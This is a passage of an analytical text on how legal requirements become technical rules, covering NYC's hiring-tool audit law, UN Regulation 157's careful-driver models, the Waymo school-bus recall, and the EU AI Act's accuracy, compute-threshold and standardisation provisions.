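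New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to specify what this meant. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases its decisions half on a software score and half on an interview therefore seems to need no audit, although many people would say that the software substantially assists those decisions. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* also reads the definition as leaving some uses unaudited. An earlier draft had included tools that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final version dropped "or modify".

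Other uses fall outside the law because the people affected don't count as candidates. The City of New York explains in its FAQ that the requirements don't apply when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply. The law therefore wouldn't cover a tool that never shows a job to older women, and the audit wouldn't measure age even if it did. Gerchick and colleagues report that *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of how the rules came about, found that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as age and disability.

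The department also broadened its definition of machine learning after public comments, so not every change narrowed the law. Because the department had the power to make rules, its definition of "substantially assist" is a fidelity loss only if it goes beyond that power. A court would have to decide whether the phrase can be read that narrowly.

### What the city's audit measures

The department turned "disparate impact" into a minimum set of calculations. An auditor must report impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the fourteen combinations of the two. The city didn't adopt 0.8 as a pass mark and requires no significance test. It states in its published answers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so an employer with low impact ratios must work out for itself whether it has broken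 those laws.

The rules illustrate the audit with an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". In this example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from using the tool. A candidate may ask for an alternative selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one.

For tools that give scores, the audit uses the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but those men all score over 90 and those women score between 60 and 70. The two scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews the 20 highest scorers will interview no women. In a January 2023 comment to the department, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned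 of a related problem, which is that score distributions with two peaks could make the metric misleading.

Small groups create the opposite problem. In the department's main example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, if the auditor explains why and still publishes the category's number of applicants and selection rate. This avoids noisy ratios, but it makes the smallest groups the least likely to have one. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often left out ratios for Indigenous applicants.

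*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and still publish different accounts of the same tool.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with audit reports and 13 with the notices that the law requires for applicants. Because each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the law's definition, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, isn't covered by it or doesn't use such a tool. The researchers called this "null compliance". Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use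 the documents.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report more than 98 per cent used applicant-tracking software. The law would not cover all of that software.

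In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This supports the case for publication, because outsiders probably would not have known about these gaps otherwise. It doesn't show that half the tools discriminate, because an audit with many ratios can easily include a low one even when low ratios are rare. In the earlier *Null Compliance* sample, 96 per cent of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. An audit can contain 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios within an audit are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

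Auditors also disagreed about how to apply the seemingly simple formula for the impact ratio. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The city doesn't allow auditors to fill these gaps by inferring people's race or sex. To see how much the gaps could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if all *x* unknown applicants belonged to it:

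selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The department's own example contains 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their published impact ratio is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1.27 if it selected them all. Under these extreme assumptions, which the researchers accepted are unlikely to hold, 70 per cent of the ratios in the real audits could fall below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

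Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. Employers without enough historical data may use test data, and the rules set no standard for it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show how the real tool treats anyone. Audits may also pool data from several employers, so a reader often can't tell how much came from the company that published the audit.

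The city had avoided setting a pass mark, but auditors and vendors still presented the results as verdicts. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic information was missing.

### Weak enforcement

The department relied largely on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's telephone hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, and those complaints never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's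 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also mention incomplete documentation of complaints. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and requesting demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could matter more than another review of published tables, because an inspector must know how an employer uses a score to decide whether the law covers that use.

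### The federal position in 2026

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so federal agencies can't abolish it, though they can stop enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII, and state and city laws remain in force.

The EEOC has since been withdrawing the documents that explained the doctrine to employers. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reports that it has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The description fits the 1978 guidelines,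 which contain the four-fifths rule. If those guidelines are rescinded, the software will still use the 0.8 threshold after the federal rule it came from is gone.

Another change directly affects New York's Local Law 144. The city council told auditors to use the racial and ethnic categories that federal regulations require employers to report each year on a form called the EEO-1, and wrote no list of its own into the law. The commission proposed ending the reporting requirement in July 2026, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), and voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Once the change takes effect, an auditor who reads the city's law literally could conclude that it no longer names any groups to compare, while one who reads it for its purpose would keep using the old list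 until the council writes a new one.

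## From a duty of safety to a numerical threshold

New York's auditors publish ratios without a pass mark. Safety regulators can rarely do the same, because somebody has to decide whether a car or a medical device may go on the market, and that decision often depends on a numerical threshold.

### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157, negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car along a motorway while the person behind the wheel stays ready to take over. They must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains "preventable" by reference to a "competent and careful human driver" and offers two computer models of that driver. An assessor can simulate a dangerous situation, and if the modelled driver avoids the crash, the collision counts as preventable.

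The driver in the first model can brake but not steer, and does not react to a neighbouring car that stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. Once the car drifts further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

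Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane at 40 km/h, so the gap between them closes at 5.56 metres per second. The slower car cuts in, moving sideways at 1 metre per second. The gap is 9.5 metres when the slower car crosses the 0.375-metre limit.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
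| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | about 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

The modelled driver needs 10 metres to avoid the other car but has only 9.5, so it hits the car at a relative speed of about 10 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable. If the delay before braking were 0.65 seconds instead of 0.75, the driver would need only 9.4 metres and the same collision would count as preventable.

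The second model gives the opposite result. It predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross, so its 0.75-second reaction time begins as soon as the other car moves sideways. It starts to brake with 7.4 metres left and avoids the crash by more than two and a half metres, even though it brakes more gently.

The main text of the regulation has a separate test for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

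time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds leaves time to react. Here the limit is 0.81 seconds. A car of ordinary width in a 3.5-metre lane would reach that point with about 0.9 seconds to go, so the system has to avoid a crash that is unpreventable under the first model. The annex states that automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and says only that "guidance can be taken" from the models. But a manufacturer who relies on the first model alone could wrongly conclude that this crash is excusable.

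Both models also leave out a good deal of careful driving. They cover three situations: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. A human driver might see an indicator flash, or notice that the next lane is about to end, and slow down before another car moves sideways. The regulation separately requires "anticipatory behaviour" but does not quantify it.

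### Are the models competent and careful?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary cars on American roads. In each one, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video and radar, removed the driver's braking, and let each model control the car. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

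The first model braked in 34 events, later than the human driver in 27 of them. Its median delay across all 34 was half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model waits the same fixed time however fast the other car moves, while a person would probably react sooner to a more urgent threat. The second model avoided every crash but braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of 38 events, five times by more than two seconds. Once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

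These drivers were probably not unusually careful. Two-thirds were under 35, and the recording system selected events with harsh braking or swerving, which a more alert driver might have avoided. On the other hand, the researchers left out events in which the driver was distracted or avoided a collision by steering, and the original selection included hardly any crashes. The sample is small and covers only one type of danger, but a model of a careful driver should not crash where ordinary drivers stopped in time.

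Whether this loses fidelity depends on what the regulators decided. They had the authority to adopt 0.75 seconds, so the number is law. But they adopted it as a description of a competent and careful driver, and Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source for the values. If the description is wrong, approved cars may be less safe than the regulation's wording requires. The second model may err in the other direction by treating some crashes as preventable when no careful driver could have prevented them.

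Newer rules rely less on fixed numbers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, which must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats that driver as a "general concept" and does not presume that any one method of comparison is better. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. According to a GlobalAutoRegs account of a March 2026 meeting, the drafts rely more on a manufacturer's overall safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. This avoids writing a doubtful reaction time into law, but each manufacturer must choose its own, and two approved cars may have met different tests.

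### A safe distance in temporal logic

A car also has to obey traffic rules. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic tells drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program can then check a recorded or planned journey against it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). A simplified rule in the same style might read:

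```
always (
  if   other car is in my lane
  and  other car is in front of me
  and  other car did not cut in during the last 3 seconds
  then gap >= safe distance
)
```

Almost every term needs a definition that the Convention doesn't give. A car changing lanes may have two wheels in each lane, so the coder has to decide when it is "in my lane". The three-second exception exists because a car that cuts in can leave the driver behind without a safe gap through no fault of their own. Regulation 157 makes a similar exception but requires only that the system restore the distance "at the next available opportunity" without harsh braking.

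The safe distance also has to come from somewhere. If both cars travel at speed *v*, the follower reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *b*, and the leader brakes at *c*, the follower needs

distance = v × t + v² / 2b − v² / 2c

A coder could defend any of three following distances at 60 km/h as "sufficient". Two are calculated with the values in Regulation 157's second driver model. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the vehicle ahead braking at 7 metres per second squared, the following vehicle needs 15.8 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, or 29.4 metres if it brakes at a comfortable 4 and stops two metres short of the vehicle ahead. The third is 26.7 metres, which the regulation's table of following distances requires for a passenger car at that speed.

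If the formula says a car must "always" keep a safe distance, a car that is ten centimetres too close for a tenth of a second breaks it, though no police officer would act on that. The coder can add a tolerance, but must then invent another number. German law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a "compelling reason". The coder can list some reasons, such as a child in the road, or leave the term for somebody else to judge, as Sergot and colleagues did with "good character".

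A formal rule still has a clear advantage over a vague instruction. Two engineers who disagree about a safe distance can find the exact term on which they differ, and a program can check millions of kilometres of driving against either engineer's version of the rule.

### Waymo and the school bus

Some traffic rules need hardly any of this work. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. Temporal logic can express this as a requirement that a car that has stopped for the bus stays stopped until the signals go off. Yet driverless cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly broke this rule.

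On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation that October. In an NHTSA email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. Topka asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, as the district had requested.

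A self-driving car can illegally pass a stopped school bus for different reasons. If a programmer mistranslates the rule by treating the bus's stop arm like an ordinary stop sign, the car will stop briefly and then drive on at every bus. In a perception error, the program contains the right rule, but the car doesn't detect the flashing lights. In a planning error, the car has the right rule and the right information, but its software gives priority to another goal.

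Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) points mainly to planning. Its software had a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on. The feature had not caused this before the release, so testing the older software would not have revealed the conflict. Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

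This planning error can also be seen as a mistranslation of the law. Texas law contains no exception for a driver who thinks the bus driver wants to get past. By giving the courtesy feature priority over the school-bus rule, the software in effect added one, without approval from anyone with legal authority. A company can encode the school-bus rule perfectly and still lose its meaning by giving it the wrong rank, because ranking two rules is part of interpreting them. The same was true for coders who had to put one section of the Copyright Act above another.

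An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, a Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car may have applied the rule as written, but to false information. A program checking the car's behaviour against the formula would have reported compliance if it had relied on the same answer.

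In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), a period that includes the summer holidays.

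Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison is useful for judging risk, but it can't excuse the violation, because the Texas rule applies regardless of what the average driver does. Regulation 157 similarly uses a human driver to judge which collisions are preventable, but requires compliance with traffic rules outright.

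### What counts as "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine and policing, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act gives no figure and leaves the technical detail largely to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies are still drafting.

To a computer scientist, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. The European Commission has said that the Act means something broader: how well a system performs the task its makers designed it to do. The difference matters when what a system looks for is rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Software that tells everybody they are healthy will be right almost every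 time, but it will miss every melanoma.

Four choices turn "appropriate accuracy" into a test: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have melanoma.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Healthy patients flagged, out of 9,900 | 900 | 200 |
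| Share of all answers correct | 91% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93% | 84% |
| F1 score | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the patients with melanoma whom the system flags, and the healthy patients whom it clears. It favours system A. The F1 score combines recall, the share of melanomas the system finds, with precision, the share of flagged patients who really have melanoma:

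F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It favours system B, because only about one in ten of the patients flagged by A has cancer. Researchers use both metrics for rare conditions, and either provider could choose the metric that makes its system look better.

The disagreement is about how bad each error is. System A finds 25 more melanomas than B but raises 700 more false alarms, or 28 for each extra melanoma. A is better if missing a melanoma is more than 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would probably say it is, but a clinic with a year-long waiting list for dermatologists might hesitate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people reject weighing a death against a health service's efficiency at all. Reporting missed cancers and false alarms separately at least lets a doctor or regulator see the trade-off.

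Different test data can change the ranking even if the metric stays the same. Suppose the hospital repeats the test in a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have melanoma, and each system detects melanomas and clears healthy patients at the same rates as before. The F1 scores become 0.82 for A and 0.79 for B, so A now ranks higher on F1 as well. The test set also has to include enough people of different ages and skin colours, and enough images from different cameras. Even if developers balance each characteristic separately, they may have very few patients who combine several, such as older women with dark skin.

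Setting the acceptable level is harder still, because it depends on how the software will be used. A hospital that wants to replace dermatologists' check-ups could reasonably require the software to do better than dermatologists. If the software only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, a lower level may be enough. Test results also depend partly on chance. Finding 95 of 100 melanomas is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent, so system A might not meet a minimum of 90 per cent.

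The Act requires providers to name their metrics, justify them, and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people. In most cases, though, providers assess their own systems. A provider that settles on a threshold of 90 per cent is proposing what "appropriate" means, and an authority or court may reject that proposal. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds can't work across all the uses the Act covers. This is convincing for a law that covers both exam grading and cancer detection, but less so for a single use. For melanoma screening, a regulator with medical advice could set a minimum recall so that providers don't each have to invent one.

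### Robust to what?

Robustness has the same problem and a further one. One technical standard defines it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand.

For a filter that keeps harmful videos from children, they suggest protecting precision, because blocking a few harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. For software that detects shoplifters, a shop might put up with false alerts to miss fewer thefts. The disturbances also differ. A self-driving car needs protection against people who deliberately alter what its cameras see, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

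A provider could add random noise to the melanoma images, find that system A still detects 94 of the 100 cancers, and call it robust. The test wouldn't show what happens when another hospital uses a different camera. Stability alone also means little, because software that tells every patient they are healthy gives the same answer however blurred the image is. A robustness figure therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it, and the two don't always improve together. Tamponi and colleagues cite work in which a common training technique made models more accurate but, in some cases, easier to fool on purpose.

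They want general standards to set the vocabulary and more specific ones to list the disturbances that matter in each field. That would help a provider who doesn't know where to start, but it would not settle how large a drop in performance is tolerable, which depends on the harm the drop causes.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

The AI Act does set a numerical threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

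A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold.

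Lawmakers had good reasons to choose computation. In 2023, when they negotiated this part of the Act, larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, and there was no agreed test of dangerous capability. A developer has to plan its computing budget in advance, so it knows before training begins whether it will exceed the threshold. This allows the Act to require notification within two weeks of the provider meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The threshold also spares small firms, which can't afford such training runs. Computation is much easier to check than "appropriate accuracy", since two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same total.

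The Commission can depart from the threshold in either direction. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, considering factors such as the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. It can amend the threshold itself as technology changes.

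The threshold has quickly become outdated. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, matching a model that used 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 would take about 2 × 10²³ by December 2026, roughly a fiftieth as much. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a reduction of between ninefold and 500-fold, and even a ninefold reduction would put a model with the same performance well below the threshold. However, they measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to danger.

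This had already happened by the end of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Yet V3 beat that model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

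The threshold also covers models that no longer fit the definition behind it. Which models count as "the most advanced" changes over time, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations until the Commission changes it. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations in 2023 still triggers the presumption in 2026, when it is far from the most advanced.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt Meta's 405-billion-parameter model but leave V3 even further below it. A threshold low enough to cover V3 would also cover Meta's much weaker 70-billion-parameter model, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly twice as many as V3.

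Training computation has become harder to count too. The Act's recitals include computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. They don't mention the computation used to train a larger model when a smaller one is trained on its answers, although the smaller model benefits from it. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

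Even so, a crude threshold may be worth keeping as a first filter, because one of its errors is more serious than the other. A provider whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission and argue its case, which is a small burden for a company that could afford such a training run. A dangerous model below the threshold escapes the extra duties until the Commission notices it. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, a later designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the downloaded copies. The Commission therefore has more reason to look for capable models below 10²⁵ operations than to worry about harmless ones above it, and it can't find those models by counting operations.

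## Technical standards between the statute and the engineer

The AI Act sets its computing threshold in its own text, but for high-risk systems it mostly states aims and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when legislators began to set only "essential requirements" and let engineers work out the rest.

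Article 14 of the Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to turn that word into specific interface features. Suppose a harmonised standard included this clause: "The recruiter shall be able to reverse any rejection in two steps." The clause is invented, but a real one would go through the following stages.

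| Stage | Who acts | How the meaning can change | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | It leaves a requirement out or describes it narrowly | Committee of member states |
| Drafting | Experts in the committee JTC 21 | They choose what "effectively" demands | Commission observers without a vote |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies and other commenters | Comments lead to new wording | JTC 21 |
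| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They accept or reject the text | Nobody outside the standards bodies |
| Assessment | Commission | It refuses a text that misreads the Act | The Commission's own experts |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | The clause gains legal effect | Parliament, member states and courts |

### From request to citation

In May 2023 the European Commission sent its request to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The Act was still under negotiation at the time, so in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final text. The Commission's Q&A on the subject lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

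JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. The fullest official account of its work is the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the reply, seven Commission officials were registered as observers. They explained the Act to the experts and warned them about problems, but did not draft or vote. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. If the experts settled on "two steps", an official could not change it to "one" and could only warn them that the Commission might later refuse the standard.

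A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* mentions 17 organisations with partner or liaison status that can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. The national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

The Commission next compares the standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Once the reference is published, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

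This changes who has to prove what. If an authority suspects that recruiters never use the button for reversing rejections, and there is no cited standard, the company has to show that its design allows effective oversight. With a cited standard, the company can demonstrate the two steps, and the authority has to prove that Article 14 demands more. The law firm CMS stresses in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the presumption is rebuttable and does not amount to automatic approval. But an authority with a small staff may well prefer to investigate companies that followed no standard.

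If a cited standard falls short of the law, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A rejected job applicant cannot start this procedure but can still sue for discrimination, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

JTC 21 has no legal authority to narrow Article 14. The Commission can decide whether a standard satisfies the article, but it cannot amend the article by citing a standard. If the Commission's reviewers miss that "two steps" covers less than "effectively", the difference is a fidelity loss, because nobody with authority has decided on it. A company can then rely on the narrower wording against a regulator.

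### Precise, but without interpreting

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that people can verify compliance objectively. The standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements.

For a word like "effectively", these criteria conflict. Two testers who count the steps needed to reverse a rejection will get the same number. But whoever wrote the clause requiring that count has interpreted the Act, by deciding that oversight is effective when reversing a rejection is easy. Even when reversal is easy, a recruiter who sees 400 rejections a day may never look at one long enough to reverse it.

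A committee could instead set a test based on outcomes, for example that recruiters shown 100 rejections, ten of them plainly wrong, must reverse at least eight of the ten. This is much closer to the purpose of Article 14, but somebody has to set the threshold of eight, define "plainly wrong" and find the recruiters.

The easiest way to satisfy the checklist is to write a process clause, such as "The provider shall define, document and review its measures for human oversight." An auditor can objectively verify that the document exists, and the clause involves almost no legal interpretation. But it leaves the provider to decide what counts as adequate human oversight. One company may require recruiters to open every rejected application while another supplies a button that nobody uses, and both would comply.

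In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the existing drafts. The main problems they found were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The review let the experts correct the drafts before anyone could rely on them, an advantage over the Ombudsman's check of robodebt's business rules, which took place after the system was running.

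### A standard for the company, not the product

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to go from request to citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it, 2026/2274, was published there on 14 October. The citation came almost three and a half years after the first request. The Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

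EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Providers must write down policies, procedures and instructions, including how they test a system before, during and after development, manage data and report serious incidents. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard gives requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and is not specific to any sector. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, calls it a "structured framework".

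Article 17 already regulates a process, so the standard did not turn an outcome into one. That probably made it easier to write than a standard on accuracy, where the experts must address how many mistakes are too many. The standard does fit badly with the item on the Commission's checklist that requirements are supposed to concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, because a quality management system is a feature of the company.

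People can read too much into conformity with EN 18286. The maker of the melanoma software that missed 30 cancers in 100 could have a written testing procedure, follow it before every release, file the results and satisfy the standard completely. The company would then be presumed to comply with Article 17. Whether the software is accurate enough depends on Article 15, which EN 18286 doesn't cover. A hospital that sees a brochure advertising conformity with the EU's harmonised AI standard could easily miss the distinction.

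### Two meanings of "risk"

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, and European standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can. The Commission concluded that this one could not cover Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a few hundred older women a year and hardly any of them find out. The company's risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer is small, but under the Act the harm to the women counts in full, even if it costs the company nothing. A provider could therefore follow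 the international standard conscientiously and still fail to manage risk as the Act defines it.

Defenders of the system can fairly cite this example, because officials found the mismatch before the standard had any legal effect, even though it was in a single common word of the kind that people who code statutes often overlook. The example also shows how much depends on the Commission's review, since ISO/IEC 42001 had already been through an international consensus process without anyone needing to ask what the AI Act meant by "risk".

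### The law waits for its standards

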